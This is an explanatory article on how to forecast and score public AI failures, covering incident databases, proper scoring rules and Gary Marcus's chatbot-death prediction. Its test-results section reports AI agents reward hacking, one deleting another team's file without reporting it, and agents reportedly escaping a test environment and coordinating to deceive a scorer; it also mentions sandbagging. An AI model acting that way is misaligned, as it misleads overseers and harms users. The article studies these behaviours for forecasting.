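# Forecasting the next publicly embarrassing AI failures: how to make specific predictions and score them

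## AI incidents and how a forecast of one is scored

Forecasting AI failures means stating in advance which failures of AI systems will become public, by what date and with what probability, then checking those statements against events. Most public warnings about AI are not this specific. "Chatbots will embarrass their makers" is almost certainly true, but it can't be proven wrong because it has no deadline and any rude reply would confirm it. A more specific, invented example is "There is a 20% probability that, between 1 January and 31 March 2027, a court or tribunal will order an airline to compensate a passenger for false information from the airline's chatbot." After the quarter ends, anyone can check this against the published rulings. Both statements are predictions because they assert that something will happen, but only the second is a forecast, which also needs a deadline and either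 a probability or, for a quantity, a number with a range.

Few AI failures end in a court ruling, so people have to check most forecasts against a list of AI incidents. The people who keep these lists disagree about what to include.

### What counts as an AI incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of AI failures that volunteers supply and human editors curate. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. "Alleged" means that the editors record what sources claim without judging whether it is true. "Implicated" means roughly that the harm would probably not have happened in the same way without the system. In a near harm, something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, it is a near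 harm if a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who cloned a relative's voice, but usually not if a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the built-in safeguard worked.

The AIID classifies a danger that has not yet produced an event as an "issue" rather than an incident. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, called the incident definition "eventy", meaning that it requires an event. A paper showing that a class of models is vulnerable to some attack therefore describes an issue, however alarming the attack.

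The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines incidents differently. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, published in May 2024, calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident more fully as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal obligations, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The case of the customer whom the bank employee rescued would therefore be an incident in the AIID but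 probably a hazard in the OECD's monitor. Two people who forecast "an AI incident involving voice cloning" could score the same event differently, depending on which definition they used.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Laws passed since the OECD began its work use even narrower terms, several of which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The European Union's AI Act covers "serious incidents", such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models, including a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt. An airline chatbot that misstates a refund policy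 would almost certainly fall outside both laws, but a passenger's lost money would be enough for the AIID to include it.

A forecaster who predicts an AI incident may mean that a system misbehaves, that somebody comes to harm, or that the press reports it. Sometimes all three happen together. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed one such case, in which an Australian patient's doctor used an AI scribe to transcribe an appointment. The scribe reportedly added a false claim of psychedelic-mushroom use to the patient's medical record, which caused her considerable distress, and Australia's public broadcaster ran the story.

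Misbehaviour by an AI system, harm and publicity often occur separately. When a lawyer's AI tool invents a court case and a colleague catches it in the draft, the tool has misbehaved without causing harm or publicity. Atherton and McGregor count the same invention as an incident once the lawyer files it in court. A chatbot's offensive reply that spreads across social media gets publicity but may do little harm to anyone except the company. Under their guide, a false or offensive response is not automatically an incident, and editors should look for consequences such as reliance on the answer, disclosure of private information or psychological injury. But the guide also lists reputational injury among the harms that count, so an editor could plausibly classify a viral embarrassment either way. A forecaster who wants to predict embarrassment would do better to write the forecast in terms of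 press coverage or a company's public apology than to depend on a database entry.

The choice also greatly changes the probability. Hundreds of millions of people use the largest chatbots, so at least one of these chatbots will almost certainly give a false answer today. A forecast of misbehaviour is therefore informative only if it specifies a rate, such as one bad answer in a thousand. Forecasts of harm or press coverage can reasonably be about single events.

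### Who keeps the records, and what they miss

The AIID opened to the public in 2020. In *When AI Systems Fail*, Partnership on AI's launch announcement, Sean McGregor named two models for it: the incident records that helped make flying safer, and the catalogue of software vulnerabilities that security engineers share. He wanted product managers and engineers to be able to look up past failures before repeating them, and researchers to be able to track how the rate of some kinds of incident, such as those involving policing, changes over time. The archive is less well suited to tracking rates. In their 2026 guide, Atherton and McGregor call it weakest when people treat it as a complete statistical census.

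The database still relies on people to submit material by hand. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles about failures that they happen to read. Editors then decide whether each article describes a new incident or adds a report to an old one. If ten newspapers cover one robotaxi crash, the database records ten reports and one incident, and editors normally add a later lawsuit over the crash to the same entry.

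The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automated. A commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. About 1,000 of these groups each day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The software also classifies each article separately, and if the results disagree with the group's label, the group takes the most common article label. Another model merges entries that seem to describe the same event. The OECD's methodology gives the daily total as around 10 incidents and hazards in one passage and 30 in another, so anyone forecasting the monitor's output would do better to count the entries directly.

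These methods produce very different archives. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026, the AIID held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Part of the gap is due to duplication, because the monitor gathers articles on an event for only four days and is likely to treat later coverage as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues coded 499 incidents by hand for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). They excluded the monitor because it is curated automatically and, in their judgment, uses a broader definition of an incident.

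AI incident databases miss far more harms than they count twice. Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a funnel. A harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record of it must survive, and that record must reach someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. Losses multiply across these six stages, so if half of the remaining cases passed each one (a made-up figure), the database would list one harm in 64.

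In their self-harm study, the researchers found 12 matching AIID entries for 2025, only six of them about individual people. From OpenAI's published figures on its users, they estimated that chatbots responded badly to someone discussing suicide or self-harm in about 4 million American conversations that year. They have only medium confidence in this estimate, which assumes that people use other companies' chatbots as they use ChatGPT. Most of these conversations would not qualify as incidents even if an editor could read them. The ratio of 12 to 4 million therefore exaggerates how much the database misses by its own standard, though any plausible correction would still leave a gap.

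Incident databases omit some kinds of failure more than others. Li and colleagues note that a database of single events will rarely contain harms that build up over months or years, such as the slow loss of a skill. Atherton and McGregor expect rich countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be over-represented, and warn that a lack of records for a country or sector is not evidence that nothing went wrong there. Mengesha and colleagues place at the well-documented end a case in which an American chatbot produces a shocking output, the output goes viral, and the company issues a statement. This is almost exactly the kind of failure that concerns a forecaster of embarrassments, and its public record is about as good as these records get, whereas someone forecasting biased credit scoring in a small country has no usable record.

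The number of recorded AI incidents can rise because reporters pay more attention, because more people use the systems, or because the systems do more harm per use. Mengesha and colleagues stress that the raw number mixes all of these, so even good records do not measure how dangerous AI is. The count also depends partly on convention, which alone can decide whether a forecast of "at least five incidents" succeeds. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count a failure once or many times when it recurs or spreads across many deployments of one model.

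### From a warning to a score

Anyone who wants credit for foreseeing AI failures first has to generate predictions, which takes some idea of how the systems fail and where companies are about to deploy them. They then have to record each prediction before the event, with a deadline, a probability, resolution criteria (the written rules for deciding whether the event happened) and a resolver (the person or source that applies the rules). Finally, they have to score the results.

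Commentators usually skip the scoring, and without it the other two jobs prove little, because a person who predicts a hundred failures will see some of them happen. Someone who claims to understand how AI fails should predict better than a person with no insight who merely looks up the base rate, which is how often the same kind of event happened in comparable past periods. If tribunals had issued a ruling like the one in the airline example in 4 of the past 20 quarters, the base rate would be 20% per quarter. Choosing comparable periods takes judgement, since a quarter in which few airlines had chatbots is a poor guide to one in which most do.

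Weather forecasters worked out how to score probabilities long before anyone needed to for AI. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, remarked that the checking of weather forecasts had already been controversial for more than half a century, and proposed the score that now carries his name. Let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a single forecast,

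Brier score = (p − y)²

and for a set of forecasts it is the average of these squares. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible result. The main alternative, the log score, takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened: p if the event occurs, 1 − p if it does not. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, put a minus sign in front so that lower is better here too:

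Log score = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to the airline ruling and 20% to an unrelated failure at a hospital, and only the ruling happens. The airline forecast has a Brier score of (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and a log score of 1.61. The hospital forecast scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 and 0.22. The averages are 0.34 and 0.92, which are worse than the 0.25 and 0.69 the forecaster would have scored by giving 50% to both. But two forecasts are too few to judge a forecaster by. If the forecaster gives 20% to each of ten events and two of them happen, the average Brier score is 0.16, while giving 50% to each would still score 0.25.

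The forecaster might wonder whether shading the number would help: down towards zero, since the event will probably not happen, or up, so as to look prescient if it does. With a proper scoring rule neither pays. A rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they actually believe, and strictly proper if every other number gives a worse expected score. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the forecaster believes b and states q, the expected score is

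b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q² = (q − b)² + b(1 − b)

The last term does not depend on q, and the first term reaches its minimum of zero when q equals b. The log score is also strictly proper.

Some rules that look sensible fail this test. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, lists the absolute gap |y − q| as a possible penalty alongside the other two. The table shows the penalty that someone who believes the probability is 20% should expect under each rule, where lower numbers are better.

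| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Expected absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | infinite | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Under the absolute gap, the best move is to announce that the event will not happen. Entrants in a contest that used this rule would have an incentive to round every forecast to "yes" or "no", losing the information that probabilities carry.

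The Brier and log scores differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. If a forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it happens, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log score is 4.6. At 0.01%, the Brier score rises only to just under 1, while the log score doubles to 9.2. At 0%, the log score is infinite. This matters for AI failures because many of them seem too strange to be given more than a tiny probability until they occur. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. They also warn that different proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. A forecaster should therefore name the rule before the results come in.

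### Calibration and skill

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of fifty events a 20% chance, about ten happen. If twenty-five happen instead, the probabilities were too low, and if only two happen, they were too high. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, because a forecaster who always quotes the base rate will be calibrated as long as that rate stays the same. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) pairs calibration with sharpness, which is how close forecasts are to 0 or 100%, and describes good forecasting as being as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

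Skill measures how much better a forecaster does than a simple baseline such as the base rate. With the Brier score, where a perfect forecaster scores zero, the formula that Gneiting and Raftery give reduces to

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, the baseline gets 0, and a negative score means the forecaster would have done better to copy the baseline. Suppose some kind of chatbot incident occurs in one month out of five. A baseline forecast of 20% every month has an expected Brier score of 0.16. An expert knows that these incidents cluster around product launches. One month in five has a launch, and incidents happen in half of those months and in one in eight of the others. The expert therefore forecasts 50% in launch months and 12.5% in the rest. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the expert's expected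 Brier score is 0.1375, which gives a skill score of about 0.14. The expert's knowledge is useful but improves the score only modestly, so it takes many forecasts to distinguish the improvement from luck.

Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only when forecasters have answered exactly the same questions, since some events are much easier to predict than others, and dividing by a baseline's score to get a skill score corrects for this only roughly. They add that a skill score is generally not proper, even when the score it is based on is. The baseline's score depends on how events turn out, so a forecaster can gain slightly by stating probabilities that differ from their actual beliefs. The gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. For a short list, the difference between the forecaster's Brier score and that of a baseline fixed in advance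 avoids this problem, because the forecaster's stated probabilities can't change the baseline's score.

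## Deriving predictions from past failures and current tests

Scoring rules need forecasts to score, and the obvious place to look for future AI failures is the record of past ones. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried this several years before the AI Incident Database opened. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, presented his collection as a first attempt at a public data set of AI failures and extrapolated from it to future systems. The article appeared online in November 2018 and in a journal issue the following March, but Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, had already made the same argument. (The second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft Corporation, is presumably a joke.)

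### Yampolskiy's rule and the failures he expected

Yampolskiy's 2016 preprint lists 16 failures, from the General Problem Solver in 1959, which could not solve real-world problems, to a chatbot that became verbally abusive on Twitter in 2016. He left out hacking and other deliberate causes, and included only the first failure of each kind. He saw an exponential trend in the dates. A later version of the list, in Mind Matters' *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually* (2020), has 20 entries, 13 of them from 2015 and 2016. This clustering is weak evidence of a trend, because recent failures are the easiest to find. The 2020 version also has no entries after 2016, although AI certainly continued to fail in new ways.

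Yampolskiy drew a rule from the list: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." He granted that it might seem trivial but called it a powerful tool for prediction, and in the preprint he applied it to eight kinds of product. He predicted, for example, that joke-writing software would sometimes not be funny and that sarcasm detectors would confuse sarcastic and sincere remarks. AI doctors would misdiagnose some patients in ways a human doctor would not. Employee-screening software would be systematically biased and so hire low performers, and a Mars robot would misjudge its surroundings and fall into a crater.

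Two of these soon came true, at least loosely. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) reported in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* that IBM's Watson had recommended unsafe cancer treatments and that Amazon's hiring AI had turned out to be sexist. A strict judge could reject both, because Watson's mistake concerned treatment rather than diagnosis, and the Amazon case shows bias but not the hiring of low performers. The Mars prediction nearly came true in January 2024, when NASA's Ingenuity helicopter lost its bearings over featureless sand and damaged its rotor blades on landing. Like the robot explorer in the prediction, Ingenuity misjudged its environment, but it didn't fall into a crater. Yampolskiy also wrote that software-generated virtual worlds "may not be compelling", which can't turn out false because of the word "may".

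The list also missed many failures, including two that Scott and Yampolskiy describe. A Chinese facial-recognition system publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking after it mistook a photo of her on the side of a bus for her. An Amazon Alexa device recorded a private conversation and sent it to a random contact. Yampolskiy's rule covers both cases in hindsight, since each system failed at something it was designed to do, but nobody could have used the rule to predict either one.

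### Why an undated prediction tells so little

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which approaches 1 as n grows, however small p is. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it a million times a day, the chance of a failure is 63% on the first day and 99.9% by the end of the first week. A prediction that the system will someday fail would therefore come true for a superb product as well as for a terrible one.

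Such a prediction would earn an excellent score. Someone who gives 99.9% to an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.000001, but anyone else could have done almost as well, so the score shows little about skill. Suppose an expert gives the failure 99.9% and a novice gives it 99%. If the failure happens, the evidence favours the expert by only 0.999 to 0.99, or about 1.01 to 1. For a dated event to which the expert gives 50% and the novice 20%, the evidence favours the expert by 2.5 to 1 if the event happens by the deadline, and the novice by 1.6 to 1 if it doesn't.

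Yampolskiy and Spellchecker set no deadline when they predict that every security system will fail: "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." The prediction is sensible advice for an engineer deciding whether to keep backups, but a forecaster cannot score it.

### From a recorded incident to a dated forecast

A doctor's AI scribe reportedly added a false claim of psychedelic-mushroom use to an Australian patient's medical record. Applied to scribes, Yampolskiy's rule predicts that transcription software will eventually write down something that nobody said. That prediction had come true long before her appointment, since Yampolskiy and Spellchecker listed transcription errors among the everyday failures of AI in 2016.

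A forecaster can do better by starting from the incident itself. The AI Incident Database calls a close repeat an "incident variant". *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) defines this as an event whose causes, harms and system characteristics resemble those of an incident already on record. If another clinic's scribe invented drug use for another patient, that would be a variant.

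Changing one element at a time gives candidates that are further from the original. If the sector is policing, a tool that drafts reports from recorded interviews might add a threat that the suspect never made. If the user is a social worker instead of a doctor, the false claim might end up in a family's file. If the product is a meeting assistant, it might add a promise that nobody made to a company's minutes.

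Each change makes the original incident weaker evidence for the prediction, so the forecaster needs to ask whether the cause would still be present. Suppose the scribe's error survived because a busy doctor approved the note without reading it. Police officers who expect a defence lawyer to question them about every line may read their reports more carefully, and if they do, a similar error is less likely to survive.

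Software can help find suitable incidents. *RiskLens* (2026), a paper on transferring recorded incidents to new AI systems, describes an earlier tool called Farsight, which developers use while writing the prompt for an application. Farsight converts the prompt and the incident reports into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieves the reports whose numbers are closest to the prompt's. Russo and colleagues used the same idea to match new reports to 815 incidents in the database. Their rankings improved by 15 to 25 percentage points when they compared full descriptions as well as titles, so a forecaster would probably get better matches by searching with a paragraph about the product than with its name.

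For a newly launched product, forecasters can ask instead what it can do that its predecessor could not. An AI scribe that only drafts notes can do little harm until somebody reads and relies on one. If its maker adds a feature that fills in insurance forms from the notes, an invented sentence could reach an insurer before the doctor or the patient has seen it. The launch date also helps forecasters estimate when this failure might happen, since it can't happen before the feature exists and becomes more likely as clinics switch the feature on.

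The forecaster can then imagine the headline, "Insurer refuses woman cover after AI scribe invents drug use", and work backwards. The doctor must have left the false note uncorrected, and a form that drew on it must have reached the insurer. The patient must have found out why she was refused, and a journalist must have heard about it. The forecaster can check several of these steps today, for example by finding out which scribes send forms to insurers and whether insurers have to give reasons for a refusal. If a step is missing, the forecaster can drop the candidate or change it.

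The psychologist Gary Klein popularised this kind of exercise in 2007 as the "premortem". In his version, a project team assumes that its plan has failed and each member writes down why. Advocates usually cite a 1989 experiment in which Deborah Mitchell and two colleagues found that people gave more reasons for an event, and more concrete ones, when they had to treat it as certain to have happened. The researchers did not test whether the reasons were correct. Their experiment therefore gives some support for using premortems to identify possible failures, but it does not show that premortems improve the probabilities people assign to those failures.

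Writing a detailed scenario may even make the forecaster's probabilities worse, because detail often makes a story feel more likely, though a detailed story can't be more likely than a vaguer version of it. The insurance headline comes true only if every step leading to it happens. If there are five steps and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the headline has a chance of about 3%. The forecaster should keep the details that make the event checkable and drop those that only make it vivid. The result might read: "Between 1 January and 31 March 2027, a national newspaper or public broadcaster will report that a named person lost a job or insurance cover because an AI scribe added a false statement to that person's medical record." This version no longer depends on drug use or on the new form-filling feature. To become a forecast, it still needs a probability, and its resolution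 criteria need to define "AI scribe" and "because".

### Test results as a source of candidates

Safety tests can reveal a cause of failure before it produces a public incident. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests of AI models. One of the tests measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the worst results as 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

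Individual runs are often more useful to a forecaster than the scores. In one that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. More generally, an agent can meet its target in a way that defeats the purpose, without reporting it. A scribe could do something similar if it can't close a consultation until every required field contains text. If the doctor never asked about drug use, the scribe could invent an answer to pass the software's check. Nothing shows that this happened to the Australian patient, but a forecaster can find out which scribes have required fields and which models they run on.

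Small differences between the scores may be due to chance. Faisal notes that the confidence intervals are wide: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. An average also doesn't show where the cheating occurs. A model could score 4% by cheating in 4% of the runs of every scenario, or by always cheating in one scenario and never in the other 24. It is much easier to write a specific prediction about the second model. Forecasters can look for such weaknesses in the results Gray Swan publishes for each test environment.

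A cheating rate also depends heavily on the test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, collected examples in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). In one, the evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a test called MirrorCode.

Instructions also affect how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, but the same prompt increased cheating in four of the models.

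Other agents' behavior can have an even larger effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the group's shared record contained any work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. A company whose agents share their work could therefore see far more cheating than tests of single agents suggest.

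User reports also show a different mix of problems than a cheating test does. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents, mostly from sites that programmers use. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, labelling only 6.0% as reward hacking, 43.4% as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions. It rated 3.4% of all reports as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and users may not notice successful cheating, so the true share of reward hacking could be higher. Even so, a forecaster who drew every candidate from Gray Swan's cheating test would miss most of the problems users complain about.

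To forecast a public event from a test score, you need several more numbers. Suppose that AI scribes write 10 million notes in a quarter, and that one note in 1,000 has a required field the doctor never discussed. Suppose also that one invented entry in 1,000 makes the patient lose a job or insurance cover, and that one such case in 10 reaches the national press. These figures are made up. The table shows what follows if scribes invent entries at the same rates as three of Gray Swan's models cheat.

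| Rate of invented entries | Expected press reports in the quarter | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| 4.1% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 0.041 | 4% |
| 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0.628 | 47% |

Errors in the three guessed fractions could matter more than the choice of model. If each fraction were five times too high, the expected number of reports would be 125 times too high, while the best and worst models differ by a factor of 78. A better estimate of how often a behavior occurs in real use would remove one source of error, and OpenAI has tried to forecast such rates before releasing a model. The estimates of harm and press coverage would remain just as uncertain.

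Cheating in tests is still relevant to real events. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that a model's small cheats are a warning about settings where more is at stake. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. He also recounts how, in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. A forecaster who knew how often agents cheat could reasonably have predicted that some would try to leave a test environment, but would have needed much more information to predict the target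 and the month.

### Harms and questions from language models

Language models can produce candidate failures far faster than people can. *RiskLens* describes two tools that do this for designers. AHA! takes a description of a planned AI deployment and generates examples of harm to each group involved. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the EU AI Act's risk categories. For the scribe, AHA! might list separate harms to patients, doctors and receptionists, which could remind a forecaster of people overlooked in the headline exercise.

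Mowafak Allaham and Nicholas Diakopoulos tested how good such lists are in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024). They collected descriptions of AI technologies and their reported effects from news articles, then had several language models generate negative impacts from the descriptions alone. Some were general-purpose instruction-following models, and others had extra training on the news examples. The output did well on coherence, granularity, relevance and plausibility, with only minor differences between models. The researchers also found signs that leading models favour some kinds of impact over others, and that training smaller models on news reports could widen the range. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024), by Allaham and co-authors, continues this approach and compares the types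 of harm that models generate with those in the news.

News coverage provides many examples to learn from. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham and co-authors, 2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative impacts from 16,312 articles on 157 news sites in 27 countries. That total counts descriptions rather than separate events, so a widely reported failure can appear many times. A model that learns from this material will also learn what journalists find newsworthy, which is a drawback for finding neglected harms but useful for forecasting public embarrassments.

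A list of harms can score highly for plausibility and still predict poorly, because a plausible harm may have only a one-in-a-million chance of happening this quarter. None of the four quality measures depends on whether the harm later happens. A more direct test would give a model only information from before some date, ask it for likely failures, and count how many appear in incident databases afterwards.

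Designers of these tools also have to guard against vagueness. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) prints the instructions for a tool that suggests risks during group discussions. The instructions require a specific risk in under 10 words. They give "Creates bias in the system" as a bad example and "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as a good one. The good example is much better, but it still has no company, deadline or threshold. Like Yampolskiy's prediction about employee screening, it would come true if any resume-screening product ever made the mistake.

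A detailed forecasting question can still be hard to check. The first question in one anonymous set is whether a leading Western AI company or a recognised safety auditor will confirm, by the end of 2027, that a model engaged in sandbagging (deliberately doing worse on a test than it could) without being told to. The question names five companies and includes several hundred words of definitions, yet it allows a "yes" based on private confirmation, which outsiders could not check. The ten research questions attached to it are repetitive, and five of them cite the same article by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Repetition is also a problem in a list of forecasts, because twenty rewordings of "an AI scribe invents a fact" will mostly succeed or fail together and so provide little more evidence of skill than one would.

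Each candidate failure still needs a probability, and language models have become fairly good at estimating those too. ForecastBench, run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, continually tests models and people on events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in its training data. In October 2025 the institute reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in past forecasting contests, scored a better 0.081. The best models already did better than the general public, and the institute projected from the trend that they would match superforecasters around November 2026, give or take about a year. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4.5, so the gap may well have closed.

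Many ForecastBench questions concern subjects with long records, such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflict. The scribe forecast has no such record, so a model's answer would rest on guesses about how often invented entries harm patients and how often journalists find out, just as a person's would.

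## Two commentators' warnings: a chatbot death and a coding-agent disaster

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology, is one of the best-known critics of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In December 2022 *Wired* published his prediction, which is much easier to check than Yampolskiy's because it has a deadline. Marcus later restated it in *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, writing that we would see "the first chatbot-related death in 2023, perhaps by suicide". In January 2026 Simon Willison, a programmer with a widely read blog about AI, said that AI coding tools were due a "Challenger disaster" within a year. Neither man gave a probability.

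### The death that Marcus counts

In March 2023, Belgian newspapers reported the suicide of a man in his thirties, a father of two, who had spent about six weeks talking intensely with a chatbot named Eliza. Eliza ran on GPT-J, a freely available language model, in an app called Chai. The AI Incident Database's *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023), a copy of a *Brussels Times* article, quotes his widow saying he would still be here without the conversations. It also mentions signs of trouble about two years earlier. The headline wrongly names ChatGPT, a mistake Marcus also noticed in other coverage.

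Marcus wrote, in a list of questions and answers about the case, that no one could fully establish that the chatbot caused the death. He said it was "certainly not" wholly responsible, because the man was already vulnerable, and argued only that it may have contributed. He cited the widow, the opinion of a mental-health professional, and a transcript of the last exchange, in which the chatbot failed to respond to clear signs of danger. This is good evidence that the chatbot handled a crisis badly, but it can't show that the man would otherwise have lived.

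The AI Incident Database lists the case as incident 505, with the word "reportedly" in the title. The OECD monitor's entry, *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), includes an AI-generated explanation that attributes the death directly to the chatbot's use, a stronger claim than Marcus makes. The explanation also describes the chatbot as ChatGPT-based, although the summary above it correctly names GPT-J.

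Whether the prediction came true therefore depends on what "chatbot-related" means. It came true within four months if the term covers a death that credible people blamed on a chatbot. A reader in the online discussion *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide* noted at the time that Marcus had predicted exactly this. The Belgian case does not settle the question if the chatbot must demonstrably have caused the death.

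Marcus has since added the cases of Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, American teenagers whose parents sued the makers of the chatbots their sons had used. He also wrote about Austin Gordon, who took his own life in late 2025. Chat logs reportedly show Gordon trying to resist ChatGPT's alleged encouragement. By the time Marcus wrote about him, OpenAI faced at least eight wrongful-death lawsuits. These cases are better documented than most AI incidents because chat logs record what the chatbot wrote. But a lawsuit only establishes what a family alleges, and the logs cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot.

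### What probability was fair in 2022?

A careful forecaster would have started with the base rate. Replika, an AI companion app, had been available since 2017, and Marcus's word "first" implies that nobody had yet reported a chatbot-related death. If an event has not happened in n comparable years, a common rule of thumb called Laplace's rule of succession gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2) for the next year. Five years without a reported death gives 1/7, or about 14%.

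Those five years were a poor guide to 2023, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If the forecaster expected people to use chatbots five times as much in 2023 as in a typical earlier year, 2023 would carry as much risk as five earlier years, and the probability would be 1 − (6/7)⁵, or 54%. Marcus wrote the passage in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, so the fair figure for him was probably nearer 14%.

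Forecasters can also estimate how many deaths people might blame on chatbots even if chatbots did no harm. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If 10 million people regularly talked to chatbots (a made-up figure), about 900 of them would die by suicide in a year at that rate. If one in 1,000 of their families found the conversations, blamed the chatbot and spoke to a journalist, there would be a 59% chance of at least one news report. The chance would be 9% if only one family in 10,000 did so.

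Anything from about 10% to 60% was therefore defensible. In early 2023, Marcus recalled in *Don’t Go Breaking My Heart* that the essay had felt "speculative, but plausible", which fits that range. If he had said 40% and a rival who relied on the base rate had said 14%, his success would favour his forecast over the rival's by 2.8 to 1, a respectable result for one forecast. The calculation about coincidence also shows that the prediction could have come true even if Marcus was wrong about the danger.

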